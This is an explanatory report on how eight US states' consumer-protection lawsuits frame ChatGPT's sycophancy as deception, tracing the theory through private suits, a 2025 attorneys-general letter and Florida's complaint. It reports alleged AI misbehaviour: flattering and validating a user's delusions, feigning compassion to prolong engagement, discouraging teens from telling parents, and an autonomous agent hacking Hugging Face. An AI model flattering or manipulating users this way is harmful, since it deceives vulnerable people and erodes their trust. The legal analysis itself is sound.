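# Sycophancy as a consumer-fraud claim in the eight state lawsuits against OpenAI

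## The eight lawsuits and their claim about ChatGPT's agreeableness

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Each filed in their own state's courts under that state's consumer protection law. The main charge in all eight suits is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. In a smaller part of the suits, the states allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to agree with its users and imitate compassion so that they would trust it and stay longer, and that the company hid this from them.

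AI researchers call the first of these behaviors sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. (The model is the trained software that produces the chatbot's replies.) Researchers have mostly treated sycophancy as a technical fault, while the eight states treat it as something closer to a concealed product defect. Whether a court should accept the states' view depends on facts about ChatGPT and OpenAI and on the wording of eight different statutes.

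### The parties and the courts

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list the court in which each state filed.

| State | Court | Attorney general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona | Maricopa County Superior Court | Kris Mayes |
| Arkansas | Faulkner County Circuit Court | Tim Griffin |
| Idaho | Ada County District Court | Raúl Labrador |
| Iowa | Polk County District Court | Brenna Bird |
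| Kansas | Shawnee County District Court | Kris Kobach |
| Montana | Lewis and Clark County District Court | Austin Knudsen |
| Nebraska | Buffalo County District Court | Mike Hilgers |
| West Virginia | Mason County Circuit Court | JB McCuskey |

All of the attorneys general except Mayes are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer. The Reuters journalist who broke the story called the filings the most significant coordinated action states have taken against an AI company, as Stanciuc reported in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026). The group is small compared with the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. Florida had already sued OpenAI on its own in June, and dozens of private plaintiffs have also sued. California followed in November, also over safety claims it considers deceptive, according to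 Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

### What kind of case this is

An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer. These are civil rather than criminal cases, so the state asks a judge for money and for orders that change how the company behaves. The attorney general also does not need an injured customer to act as plaintiff. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) quotes Bird, Iowa's attorney general, as saying that Iowa law lets her "step in on behalf of the whole group of Iowans" whom a company has hurt. She can therefore sue over how OpenAI dealt with everyone in Iowa, while a bereaved parent who sues has to show what ChatGPT did to one child.

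She and the others rely on consumer protection statutes, which are state laws that ban deceptive, and often unfair, conduct in selling goods or services and that the attorney general can enforce. Legislatures passed these laws because private fraud suits served ordinary buyers badly. Few people hire a lawyer over a small purchase, and those who sue for fraud generally have to prove that the seller knowingly lied and that they relied on the lie. The legislatures also wrote the laws broadly, without listing products, so statutes that predate chatbots can apply to them. The privacy group EPIC wrote that "No law has an AI exemption" in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

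A complaint, which Iowa calls a petition, opens a civil suit by setting out the facts the plaintiff expects to prove and the laws it believes those facts violate. At that stage, the defendant has not yet answered and no judge has weighed any evidence. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* says the eight lawsuits contain allegations for the courts to consider, and that no court has made findings against OpenAI.

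Some of the allegations are also second-hand. Iowa cites suits by parents who blame ChatGPT for a child's death. Arizona writes that "there have been allegations" of mass shooters receiving help from ChatGPT, in a passage Kampmark reproduces in *Defective Products* (2026). Arizona's wording is accurate, but it adds no evidence to the underlying cases, which other plaintiffs still have to prove.

### Why eight suits and not one

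The states coordinated their lawsuits. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight share counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical. Bird, Kobach, Hilgers and McCuskey announced their suits together at the Iowa Capitol. Bird quoted a recent remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that people ought to put up with "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and she answered that the attorneys general "refuse to accept that".

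Bird said she filed separately because her authority to act for Iowans comes from an Iowa statute, so she took the case to an Iowa court. Each of her colleagues can do the same under their own consumer fraud act. Hilgers wanted Nebraskans to judge the harm done in Nebraska. "I want to make sure that Nebraska parents are on a Nebraska jury," he said. The states can still pool their work. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* had already described an earlier Kentucky complaint as a template whose theories other states could adapt to their own statutes, and the eight have done something similar among themselves.

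Kobach said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had submitted more than 150 bills and most never got a committee vote. Labrador had also defended the states' right to act before this suit was filed. In *Attorney General Labrador Pushes Back Against Federal Overreach*, a November 2025 statement from the Idaho Attorney General's Office opposing a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, he argued that states "shouldn't be blocked from doing what we see as right and necessary".

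OpenAI has to answer the same factual story before eight judges, and before a ninth in Florida. But a Kansas trial judge's ruling does not bind a judge in Arizona, and the statutes differ, so the same allegation about ChatGPT's agreeableness could survive in one state and fail in another. The complaints also differ in places. Montana, for instance, adds claims under its privacy law, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

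### How much of the case is about agreeableness

Most of the states' allegations have little to do with flattery. Their primary charge, as Bernard and Hendrix read the complaints, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and supported them with a 12+ or 13+ age rating for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, among other things. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, fed paranoia and delusions, and encouraged or assisted violence and suicide. Iowa cites parents who say that ChatGPT told their teenage son a combination of drugs was safe, and that he died after taking it. A second charge is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with parents, authorities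 or friends, as Levy reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Other allegations concern bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking, and OpenAI's autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, one of which hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Idaho writes of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states also argue that all of this makes OpenAI liable for public nuisance, an older legal claim about endangering the health of a community.

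The attorneys general set the same priorities in public. The Arizona Attorney General's Office describes the deception as one about ChatGPT's safety in the full title of *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Kampmark lists statements that the states call false, including claims that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, strengthens critical thinking, can file tax returns and give reliable medical advice, and can work like a team of experts without supervision. None of these is a promise that ChatGPT will be candid or will not flatter.

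So the states cannot simply point to an advertisement about candor and show that it was untrue, but they could make other arguments. They can argue that excessive agreement makes some of the broader promises false, since a chatbot that endorses whatever a user already believes is not "trustworthy and reliable" (another claim that they dispute) and does little for critical thinking. They can also argue that OpenAI had a duty to disclose the behavior and did not, or that the warm manner is itself the misrepresentation. The general charge is broad enough for any of these arguments because it covers deception about ChatGPT's "characteristics", "quality" and "risks" as well as its safety.

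Agreeableness also helps explain the other harms alleged in the case. According to Open Magazine, the reasoning is that users come to trust a reassuring chatbot, and then give its answers more weight when they are vulnerable. On this account, that trust makes the bad medical advice and reinforced delusions more damaging. The sycophancy claim is therefore more important than its share of the pages suggests. But a state could fail to prove that sycophancy was a fraud and still win on dangerous advice or children's data.

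### The argument in six premises

The central sentence, which Kampmark takes from Arizona's complaint and says the other states essentially repeat, describes ChatGPT as "purposely designed to be overly agreeable and to feign human compassion". In Levy's summary of the Iowa petition, the agreeableness is also feigned, with the chatbot "pretending to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on the vulnerable". But a sycophantic chatbot really does produce the agreeable answer, rather than hiding a different verdict that it gives elsewhere. The fault is that the answer is wrong or harmful. The compassion, however, could be a pretense. The states therefore need to prove agreeableness and feigned compassion separately, even though they usually allege them together.

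Spelled out, the strand is an argument with six premises.

1. ChatGPT is sycophantic, more than its rivals. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states point to the sycophancy of "some of OpenAI's models", which is narrower than a claim about every version of ChatGPT. The comparison with rivals goes further than Arizona's phrase "overly agreeable", but that phrase needs a yardstick of some kind, and competing chatbots are an obvious one.

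2. OpenAI made it so. The word "purposely" commits Arizona to a claim about choice. It would not be enough that the behavior emerged in training and that OpenAI missed it.

3. The aim was time on the platform. Mayes alleges that OpenAI set out to attract young users and "keep them engaged for as long as possible" so that it could capture their personal data, according to Kampmark. Engagement here means how often and how long people use a product, as the company measures it. In the states' telling, more of it brings in more data and more revenue.

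4. ChatGPT feigns compassion. Bird's version is that it has been "pretending to be their fake friend". Katz (2026), in *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, summarizes a related charge, that OpenAI misled users about the risks of a chatbot that mimics human relationships. The general term for features that make software seem to have a human personality, feelings or concern is anthropomorphic design.

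5. OpenAI knew and concealed this. Griffin alleges that the company hid ChatGPT's safety risks, as Stan reported in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026), and the complaints refer to whistleblowers and other internal critics. Those warnings help this strand only if they were about sycophancy or simulated concern. A warning about rushed safety testing in general would not show that OpenAI knew of this particular trait.

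6. Consumers would have cared, and the statutes forbid it. Lawyers call a fact material when it is likely to affect a consumer's decision to buy or use a product. Many people like a friendly assistant, so the states have to show that users would have acted differently had they known how far the friendliness went, or why it was there.

The second and third premises are about what people inside OpenAI decided and why, and the complaints give two accounts of this that don't fit together easily. In one, OpenAI deliberately built an agreeable product to hold people's attention. In the other, it was careless, with an "insatiable hunger to win the AI race", and was "recklessly introducing unsafe ChatGPT models". McCuskey relied on the second account when he said that OpenAI had released its products "in an incredibly fast way". Both accounts could be true, since a company can choose a trait on purpose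 and then release it too quickly. But proof that OpenAI rushed wouldn't prove that it made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose, and if anything it leaves room for OpenAI to answer that sycophancy was a flaw it failed to catch.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded with a general statement, part of it through its spokesperson Drew Pusateri. The company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It listed parental controls, break reminders and a version of the model with safeguards for teenagers, and said it would keep working with experts. In August, two months before the suits, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with tighter guardrails. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, and that anyone under 18 needs permission from a parent or guardian.

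These points mostly answer the charge about children's safety. In the remarks that Levy and Platformer reported, OpenAI did not address the claim that it had made ChatGPT too agreeable. It did give some figures on engagement, saying that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. These figures count against the idea that ChatGPT captures teenagers in general. They are weaker evidence about the people the states are most worried about, because a low average can hide a small number of very heavy users, and they are not evidence about adults. The time people spend on ChatGPT also doesn't establish what OpenAI was aiming for.

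OpenAI also said that it wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, which may be reason enough to start with OpenAI. But the remark still challenges the first premise, because if rival chatbots flatter their users just as much, the states will find it harder to present sycophancy as peculiar to OpenAI. Even so, a company that misleads its customers is not excused because its competitors do the same.

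## How state officials came to treat sycophancy as a consumer matter

In 2025, before any state made a sycophancy claim, bereaved parents and injured users sued OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT's tendency to agree with people was a product defect. State officials took up the theory that December, describing sycophancy as something AI companies had not intended. By October 2026, they had turned it into a claim that OpenAI deceived its customers, and some of the same officials alleged that the company had chosen sycophancy.

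### The private suits: a defective product

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in November. Allan Brooks, one of the November plaintiffs, still has his chat logs, and his case shows how the theory worked.

Brooks runs a recruiting business in Ontario and had no history of mental illness, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* of November 2025. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi, and the conversation drifted to his own ideas about numbers. ChatGPT called them revolutionary, gave them a name ("chronoarithmics") and eventually told him that they could break industry-standard encryption. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time ChatGPT reassured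 him. He spent over 300 hours on it in 21 days and wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. The spell broke when he described his discoveries to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance of their being true near zero. (This is weak evidence that Gemini flatters less, since Brooks put the question to it afresh, without weeks of conversation behind it.)

Brooks's lawyers blame the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They allege that OpenAI engineered it to give "sycophantic responses that uncritically flattered and validated users" to win their trust, draw out personal details and keep them talking. OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April, but the lawyers argue that this did not help Brooks in May. They also have figures from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who ran one of Brooks's conversations through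 OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label text. Of more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, the classifiers flagged over 85% for "unwavering agreement" and over 90% for telling Brooks he was unique.

In product liability law, a maker can owe damages for a defective design even if it was careful. California courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of the design outweigh its benefits, and Brooks's lawyers argue that GPT-4o fails both tests. On this theory, sycophancy is a defect like a bad brake, so the plaintiff has to show that it injured him but not that anyone lied about it.

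The complaint contains the beginnings of a deception claim. Brooks's lawyers write that he "was not aware that ChatGPT was designed to use sycophantic responses" and that "[t]here were no warnings." They also bring a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and count his subscription fee as money lost. But that claim is about ChatGPT acting as an unlicensed psychotherapist and OpenAI marketing GPT-4o as safe, and it doesn't mention sycophancy. Even the design-defect claim refers only to "engagement-maximizing features".

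The lawyers seem to have worked from a template. The complaint refers to Brooks as "her" in several places, and its final request for relief gives his surname as Madden, presumably because the text came from another client's case. The theory was already easy to reuse, which suited the states.

### The December 2025 letter: a hazard the companies had not intended

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from across the country wrote to thirteen AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The recipients included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and several makers of companion chatbots. The signers included the attorneys general of Florida, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia, all of whom later sued OpenAI. Arizona and California did not sign.

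The attorneys general define sycophancy in a footnote as what happens when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval". The model may do this by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers instead of giving better answers. They mean replies that flatter or agree too much, validate doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions or reinforce negative emotions "in ways that were not intended".

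The letter traces sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that adjusts a model toward the answers people rate highly. People often prefer answers that match their beliefs. The attorneys general write that if a company gives too much weight to quick signals such as a thumbs-up, the model can become more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". Griffin, Labrador, Bird and McCuskey all signed the letter, but they now allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI first produced the behavior by accident and then decided to keep it, but OpenAI's lawyers will surely quote the letter.

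The attorneys general define "delusional output" broadly, as anything false or likely to mislead the user, including output that makes the software seem human. One of their examples is a chatbot telling a man that it was real and was "blushing because of YOU". Under this definition, the states treat simulated feeling as a kind of misleading statement.

The attorneys general took their biggest legal step when they called both kinds of output "dark patterns". Consumer regulators already used that term for designs that steer people against their own interests, such as subscriptions that are easy to start but hard to cancel. Once sycophancy counts as a dark pattern, a state can object to it as a way of treating customers, whether or not the state can prove that it injured a particular person. But the term normally describes something a company does deliberately, and the attorneys general had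 just called sycophancy unintended.

The letter lists nine kinds of harm that news reports and other sources had linked to chatbots:

- the deaths of a 76-year-old in New Jersey and a 35-year-old in Florida
- a murder-suicide in Connecticut
- the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California
- domestic violence, poisoning, hospitalization for psychosis, and "other delusional spirals"

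Not all of the incidents listed in the attorneys general's letter involve ChatGPT. The 14-year-old, for example, is the boy in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against another company. The list also can't show how much of the harm came from sycophancy, because the letter's definition of "sycophantic and delusional" covers almost any bad answer. But the attorneys general also say that the victims included people with no prior vulnerability. This claim matters for a consumer case because, if it is true, ordinary customers have reason to care.

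The attorneys general name four duties under their states' laws: to warn users of risks, to avoid marketing defective products, to refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and to protect children's privacy online. They tell the companies they are "concerned that you are violating those laws". The first two duties come from the same body of law as the private suits, and the third is the basis of the October cases. The letter also cites criminal statutes, licensing rules for mental health advice, and Maryland and Vermont laws on online services for children. The attorneys general write only that the companies "may" have broken the criminal and children's statutes.

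The state officials asked the companies for sixteen safeguards and gave them until 16 January 2026 to commit. Several of these would require companies to treat a chatbot like any other hazardous product, by testing models for sycophancy before release, keeping a warning permanently visible on the screen where people type, and having recall procedures ready. For the recall procedures, the letter cites a checklist from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission. The officials also asked companies to publish a log of incidents, tell users promptly if they have been exposed to harmful sycophantic output, admit outside auditors, and protect employees who raise concerns. The final three safeguards concern children and alerts to police, parents or clinicians about danger.

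Two of the requests are about money. In one, the attorneys general asked companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety." In the other, they asked companies to make named executives responsible for sycophancy and to judge staff on safety outcomes as well as on growth and revenue. The attorneys general evidently suspected that commercial pressure was part of the problem, but they did not allege that any company made its chatbot flatter people for profit.

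The letter had no legal force, so OpenAI was free to refuse, but it put the company on notice. A state that needs to prove OpenAI knew about sycophancy can rely on the letter for anything after 9 December 2025, but not for what happened to Brooks in May 2025.

### Kentucky, Florida and New York: from a letter to lawsuits

Kentucky then sued Character Technologies, whose service lets people chat with invented characters. Bloomberg Government called this complaint a blueprint for other states. It gave them a model for suing a chatbot maker under consumer law, but the model doesn't fit ChatGPT exactly, because people go to Character Technologies for a persona, while OpenAI mostly sells ChatGPT as an assistant. A state suing OpenAI therefore has to explain why an assistant's warm manner would mislead or harm anyone.

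Florida tried to treat sycophancy as a consumer matter on 1 June 2026, when it became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had opened a criminal investigation of the company in April over a mass shooting, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) brings ten separate civil claims, nine of which also name Sam Altman personally.

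| Count | Legal claim | What it alleges about ChatGPT's manner or its hold on users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unfair practices | It falsely presents itself as having human emotions, to earn trust and engagement; its features promote compulsive use |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices | The same |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | It falsely appears human, through first-person pronouns and emotive language |
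| 4 | Unfair collection of children's data | Nothing |
| 5, 6 | Negligence and gross negligence | A danger of addiction (count 6) |
| 7, 8 | Defective design and failure to warn | Teenagers can become addicted |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Teenagers can become addicted, despite assurances of safety |
| 10 | Public nuisance | Addiction, as one of several harms |

Florida's complaint "repeatedly returns" to sycophancy, as the Miami Herald reported, but only in the factual narrative before its ten counts. None of the counts uses the word. Every count incorporates that narrative, so Florida can still argue that sycophancy is one of the features promoting compulsive use, or one of the dangers OpenAI failed to warn about. The deception count, however, is about ChatGPT imitating a person rather than agreeing with one. Florida could win on all ten counts without a finding that ChatGPT is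 sycophantic.

Florida's narrative was new in presenting sycophancy as a source of income for OpenAI. The state alleges that the company earns money "through ChatGPT affirming whatever users tell it". By Florida's account, agreement keeps people talking, and long conversations supply training data and push users toward more expensive subscriptions, both of which raise OpenAI's market value. Florida retells Brooks's story to support this claim. His own suit focuses on what the delusion did to him, while Florida emphasizes that ChatGPT told him he needed a paid plan to develop his theory, and that he bought one.

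Florida's evidence for this account is weaker than its language suggests. The state describes a feature that OpenAI "rolled out in 2025" and that people have "since" called sycophancy. But the December letter, which Uthmeier signed, cites a 2024 conference paper on sycophancy in language models, so both the word and the behavior predate 2025. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy unless we know how often "yes" was the right answer.

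The state also overstates what Adler's figures cover. It gives 86% as the rate of agreement and 91% as the rate of flattery, as though both applied to everything ChatGPT wrote to Brooks. Brooks's own lawyers give the numbers for a single conversation, and the chart they reproduce from Adler shows that the rate varied between conversations. The 91% figure counts messages that affirmed Brooks's uniqueness, which is a narrower category than flattery.

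Florida's case is weakest on intent. "This is purposeful," the state writes of ChatGPT's imitation of a person, and it supports this by saying that ChatGPT's replies prolong conversations and suggest new ones. That is evidence of what ChatGPT does, and perhaps a reason to suspect a motive, but it isn't evidence of what anyone at OpenAI decided. The state quotes internal disputes at OpenAI at length, mostly from press reports, but those are about rushed testing, money and Altman's honesty. It pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

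OpenAI replied without addressing the point. In a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), the company listed its protections for minors, including a tool that predicts a user's age and a more protective mode for anyone whose age it can't establish. It answered the eight states in much the same way in October.

On 12 June, eleven days after Florida sued, New York issued OpenAI a subpoena that reportedly mentioned sycophancy. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation, but it could help New York obtain evidence that Florida lacked about why OpenAI trained ChatGPT to behave as it does. Any record of that is likely to be in OpenAI's files.

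### From Florida's wording to October's

The October complaints either borrow from Florida's or share a source with it. Florida's complaint refers to OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race"; the October complaints, filed four months later, use the phrase "insatiable hunger to win the AI race". Florida's complaint also contains an earlier version of the line about compassion. It alleges in its opening pages that children are now hooked on "a tool that feigns human compassion" to gather their data.

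Arizona makes a larger claim than Florida, that ChatGPT was "purposely designed to be overly agreeable and to feign human compassion". The claim covers every user, while Florida's sentence is about children and their data. Arizona also puts agreeableness next to compassion instead of leaving sycophancy to a later part of the narrative, as Florida did. Intent, which Florida asserted some thirty pages in, is now part of the central allegation. The eight states have more to prove than Florida did, unless they have better evidence of what OpenAI intended.

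*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* summarizes the October lawsuits as arguing that agreeableness wins the trust that OpenAI then abuses, whereas Florida argues mainly that it makes money. The October argument ties sycophancy more closely to the main charge about safety. It also suits the laws the states are using, since consumer protection often deals with customers who trust a product for bad reasons.

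In their December letter, the attorneys general treated sycophancy as an industry-wide problem and told OpenAI and twelve other companies to fix it. In October they sued only OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot was worse than its rivals. Neither the letter nor Florida's complaint had made that comparison. Several of the studies Florida relies on tested or surveyed AI chatbots in general.

### California sues over something else

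In September 2025, a month after the Raine suit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by the steps OpenAI had taken, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November 2026.

Sycophancy does not appear to be part of California Attorney General Bonta's case against OpenAI. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), describes a suit over cybersecurity incidents and accuses OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, describes the subject as AI models "going rogue". Bonta said the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News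 International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He also alleges deception, but about how safely OpenAI develops its models, not how ChatGPT talks to people.

California's suit therefore supports the eight states' broader charge that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and their portrayal of the company as rushed. It offers little support for the claim that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable and hid that it had done so. Florida's suit is still the closest precedent for that claim among the state suits, but no count in its complaint mentions sycophancy by name.

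## What the states' consumer protection laws count as deception

Arizona alleges that OpenAI "purposely" made ChatGPT too agreeable, but the state may be able to win without proving intent. Consumer protection acts ban some misleading conduct regardless of the seller's intent. Several of them are more lenient toward sellers who stay silent than toward those who make false statements. This is a problem for the states because the OpenAI statements they are known to dispute don't include a promise that ChatGPT won't flatter people.

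### How the statutes differ from fraud

Fraud is the older claim and comes from common law, the rules judges have built up through their decisions. A buyer who sues for fraud generally has to prove that the seller made a false statement about something important, knew it was false and wanted the buyer to act on it, and that the buyer relied on the statement and lost something as a result. If a dealer tells a customer that a car has never been in a crash and honestly believes it, that isn't fraud, even if the dealer is wrong. It also isn't fraud if the customer already knew about the crash.

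State legislatures removed or loosened most of these requirements. The legal guide *13.7 Consumer Fraud Act (A.R.S. § 44-1521 et seq.)* describes Arizona's statutory claim as separate from common-law fraud and traces it to lawmakers' concern that sellers have far more bargaining power than buyers. A treatise chapter, *Arizona*, calls the act "much broader in its scope" than fraud. Some states' statutes are closer to common-law fraud. A federal court ruled in 2007 that a claim under Kansas's act has the same elements as fraud except intent, according to the case notes in the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *50-627. Unconscionable acts and practices*. That ruling came in a private suit, though, not one brought by an attorney general.

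### The federal test for deception

Many state courts judge deception by a federal standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer regulator, enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) explained that it would find deception when three things are true:

1. A seller makes a representation, leaves something out or follows a practice that is likely to mislead.
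2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material.

The FTC (2016) restated the same test more than thirty years later. Because a claim only has to be likely to mislead, the agency doesn't have to find anyone who was misled. It also doesn't have to prove an injury, as the advertisers' trade association ANA (2025) notes.

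The test is whether a claim would mislead a reasonable consumer, not the most gullible one. In the FTC's example, calling American-made pastry "Danish" is not deceptive just because a few people think it comes from Denmark. But a seller can be liable for misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers, or for making a claim that has two reasonable meanings, one of them false. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. A state that proves OpenAI targeted teenagers can therefore argue that ChatGPT's warmth should be judged by how a reasonable teenager would understand it.

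The FTC treats a failure to disclose a fact as deceptive only when that fact would have corrected a misleading claim or sales practice, or something buyers reasonably but mistakenly believed. Sellers don't have to disclose everything a customer would find useful. In a case against the car dealer Peacock Buick, the FTC found it misleading to sell late-model used cars without revealing how earlier users had treated them, because people paying close to list price would assume an ordinary history. But in Leonard Porter, it dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because the agency's lawyers hadn't shown that buyers thought Alaska Natives had made them.

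A fact can be material because it is likely to affect how a consumer uses a product, even if it wouldn't affect the purchase. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, though the instructions had nothing to do with the decision to buy. This helps the states, since someone who would have signed up for ChatGPT even knowing it was sycophantic might still have checked its praise more carefully.

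The FTC presumes that explicit advertising claims are material, along with facts about health, safety or a product's central characteristics. It also presumes that an omitted fact is material when the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary customer would need it to evaluate the product. Otherwise, it may want evidence, such as a survey or a higher price for products with the feature. It doesn't judge whether consumers' preferences are wise. On that approach, neither OpenAI nor a state can win by arguing that people should like flattery more or less than they do.

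Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary customers don't take it as a factual claim, and the FTC generally doesn't pursue it. But context can turn a boast into a factual claim. When an advertiser called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the puffery defense because the phrase lent weight to other, grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna. A seller may also express opinions, unless it doesn't honestly hold them or customers would reasonably take them as statements of fact.

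The FTC is also more cautious about deception cases over inexpensive products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller who depends on repeat business has little reason to lie about them. People use ChatGPT often, and many pay little or nothing for it. But users can't easily tell deserved praise from flattery, and the states allege that flattery helps keep them coming back. If they are right, repeat business gives OpenAI a reason to flatter users rather than be honest with them.

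### Unfairness and unconscionability

A practice can be unlawful even if it misleads no one. The Iowa Legislature's *714.16 Consumer frauds* (2021 text) defines an unfair practice as one that causes "substantial, unavoidable injury to consumers" that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC used an unfairness theory when it required sellers of home insulation to disclose a standard measure of how well their product worked. Buyers had no common way to compare brands, so they couldn't protect themselves from a bad choice. Someone choosing a chatbot is in a similar position, because no label shows how much each one flatters. But a state that sues over unfairness has to prove a substantial injury and, unlike in a deception case, weigh it against whatever people gain from a friendly assistant.

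Unconscionability is about taking advantage of people. The 1973 official comment on Kansas's act describes unconscionable conduct as "over-reaching, not necessarily deception", and gives the example of selling an English-language encyclopedia to a man who reads no English. Under the text published by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, a court considers whether the seller knew, or had reason to know, that it was exploiting someone who couldn't protect his own interests because of "physical infirmity, ignorance, illiteracy" or similar reasons. The court also considers whether the deal was excessively one-sided and whether the seller gave a misleading opinion that the customer was likely to rely on.

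As an example of a misleading opinion, the comment describes a seller who has reason to know that a paint job will last less than two years but tells the buyer that "in my opinion the paint will wear like iron". Kansas can treat this as a violation, though many places would allow it as puffery.

The standard can still be hard to meet. In Kansas, a judge rather than a jury decides whether conduct was unconscionable, and in 2002 the state's supreme court found that a website's sale of Viagra during a sting operation was not.

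### Arizona's act, element by element

Arizona's main ban is one long sentence in the Arizona Legislature's *44-1522. Unlawful practices; intended interpretation of provisions*. In a case that Midpage reproduces, the state sued the car-parts chain AutoZone over violations of a law that requires shops to display their prices and not misstate them. An Arizona court divided the ban into an "act clause" and an "omission clause" in that case.

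The act clause covers deception, deceptive or unfair acts, fraud, false pretenses, false promises and misrepresentation. This list has no general state-of-mind requirement, so as worded, a seller can break the law by making a false statement it believes. False promises are an exception, because according to the guide's section *13.7.6 False Promise or Misrepresentation*, a broken promise is actionable only if the seller didn't intend to keep it when making it. The states complain that OpenAI didn't fulfill its pledge of computing power for safety research, but in Arizona that failure alone wouldn't make the pledge a false promise.

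The omission clause covers the "concealment, suppression or omission of any material fact", but only if the seller acts "with intent that others rely" on the omission. The fact must be a present or past one, and ChatGPT's behavior qualifies. Mayes would need to show that OpenAI kept quiet about sycophancy because it wanted people to keep trusting ChatGPT. She wouldn't need to show that it set out to make ChatGPT sycophantic, which is the intent her complaint stresses.

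The omission clause would apply even if sycophancy emerged by accident in training, provided OpenAI discovered it and said nothing so that users would keep relying on the answers. That account would fit the attorneys general's December 2025 letter, which described sycophancy as unintended. By using the word "purposely" in its complaint, Arizona therefore alleges more than this clause requires.

The conduct must also occur "in connection with the sale or advertisement of any merchandise". Merchandise includes services and intangibles under the Arizona Legislature's *44-1521. Definitions*, so ChatGPT can count as merchandise even though it is software.

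The conduct is unlawful "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged", so Mayes doesn't need a witness who believed ChatGPT's flattery or was harmed by it. She still has to show that the conduct was deceptive, and the legislature allows courts to use FTC and federal court interpretations as a guide in deciding that.

The Arizona Legislature's *44-1531. Violations; civil penalties* allows civil penalties only for willful violations. But it counts a violation as willful if the violator "knew or should have known" that the conduct was of the prohibited kind, so carelessness can be enough.

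### Idaho's act

The *Idaho Consumer Protection Act* instead lists nineteen banned practices. Many are familiar tricks, such as lying about a car's mileage. A flattering chatbot could fall under the ban on representing that goods or services have characteristics or benefits they lack, the catch-all for anything else "misleading, false, or deceptive to the consumer", or the ban on unconscionable conduct.

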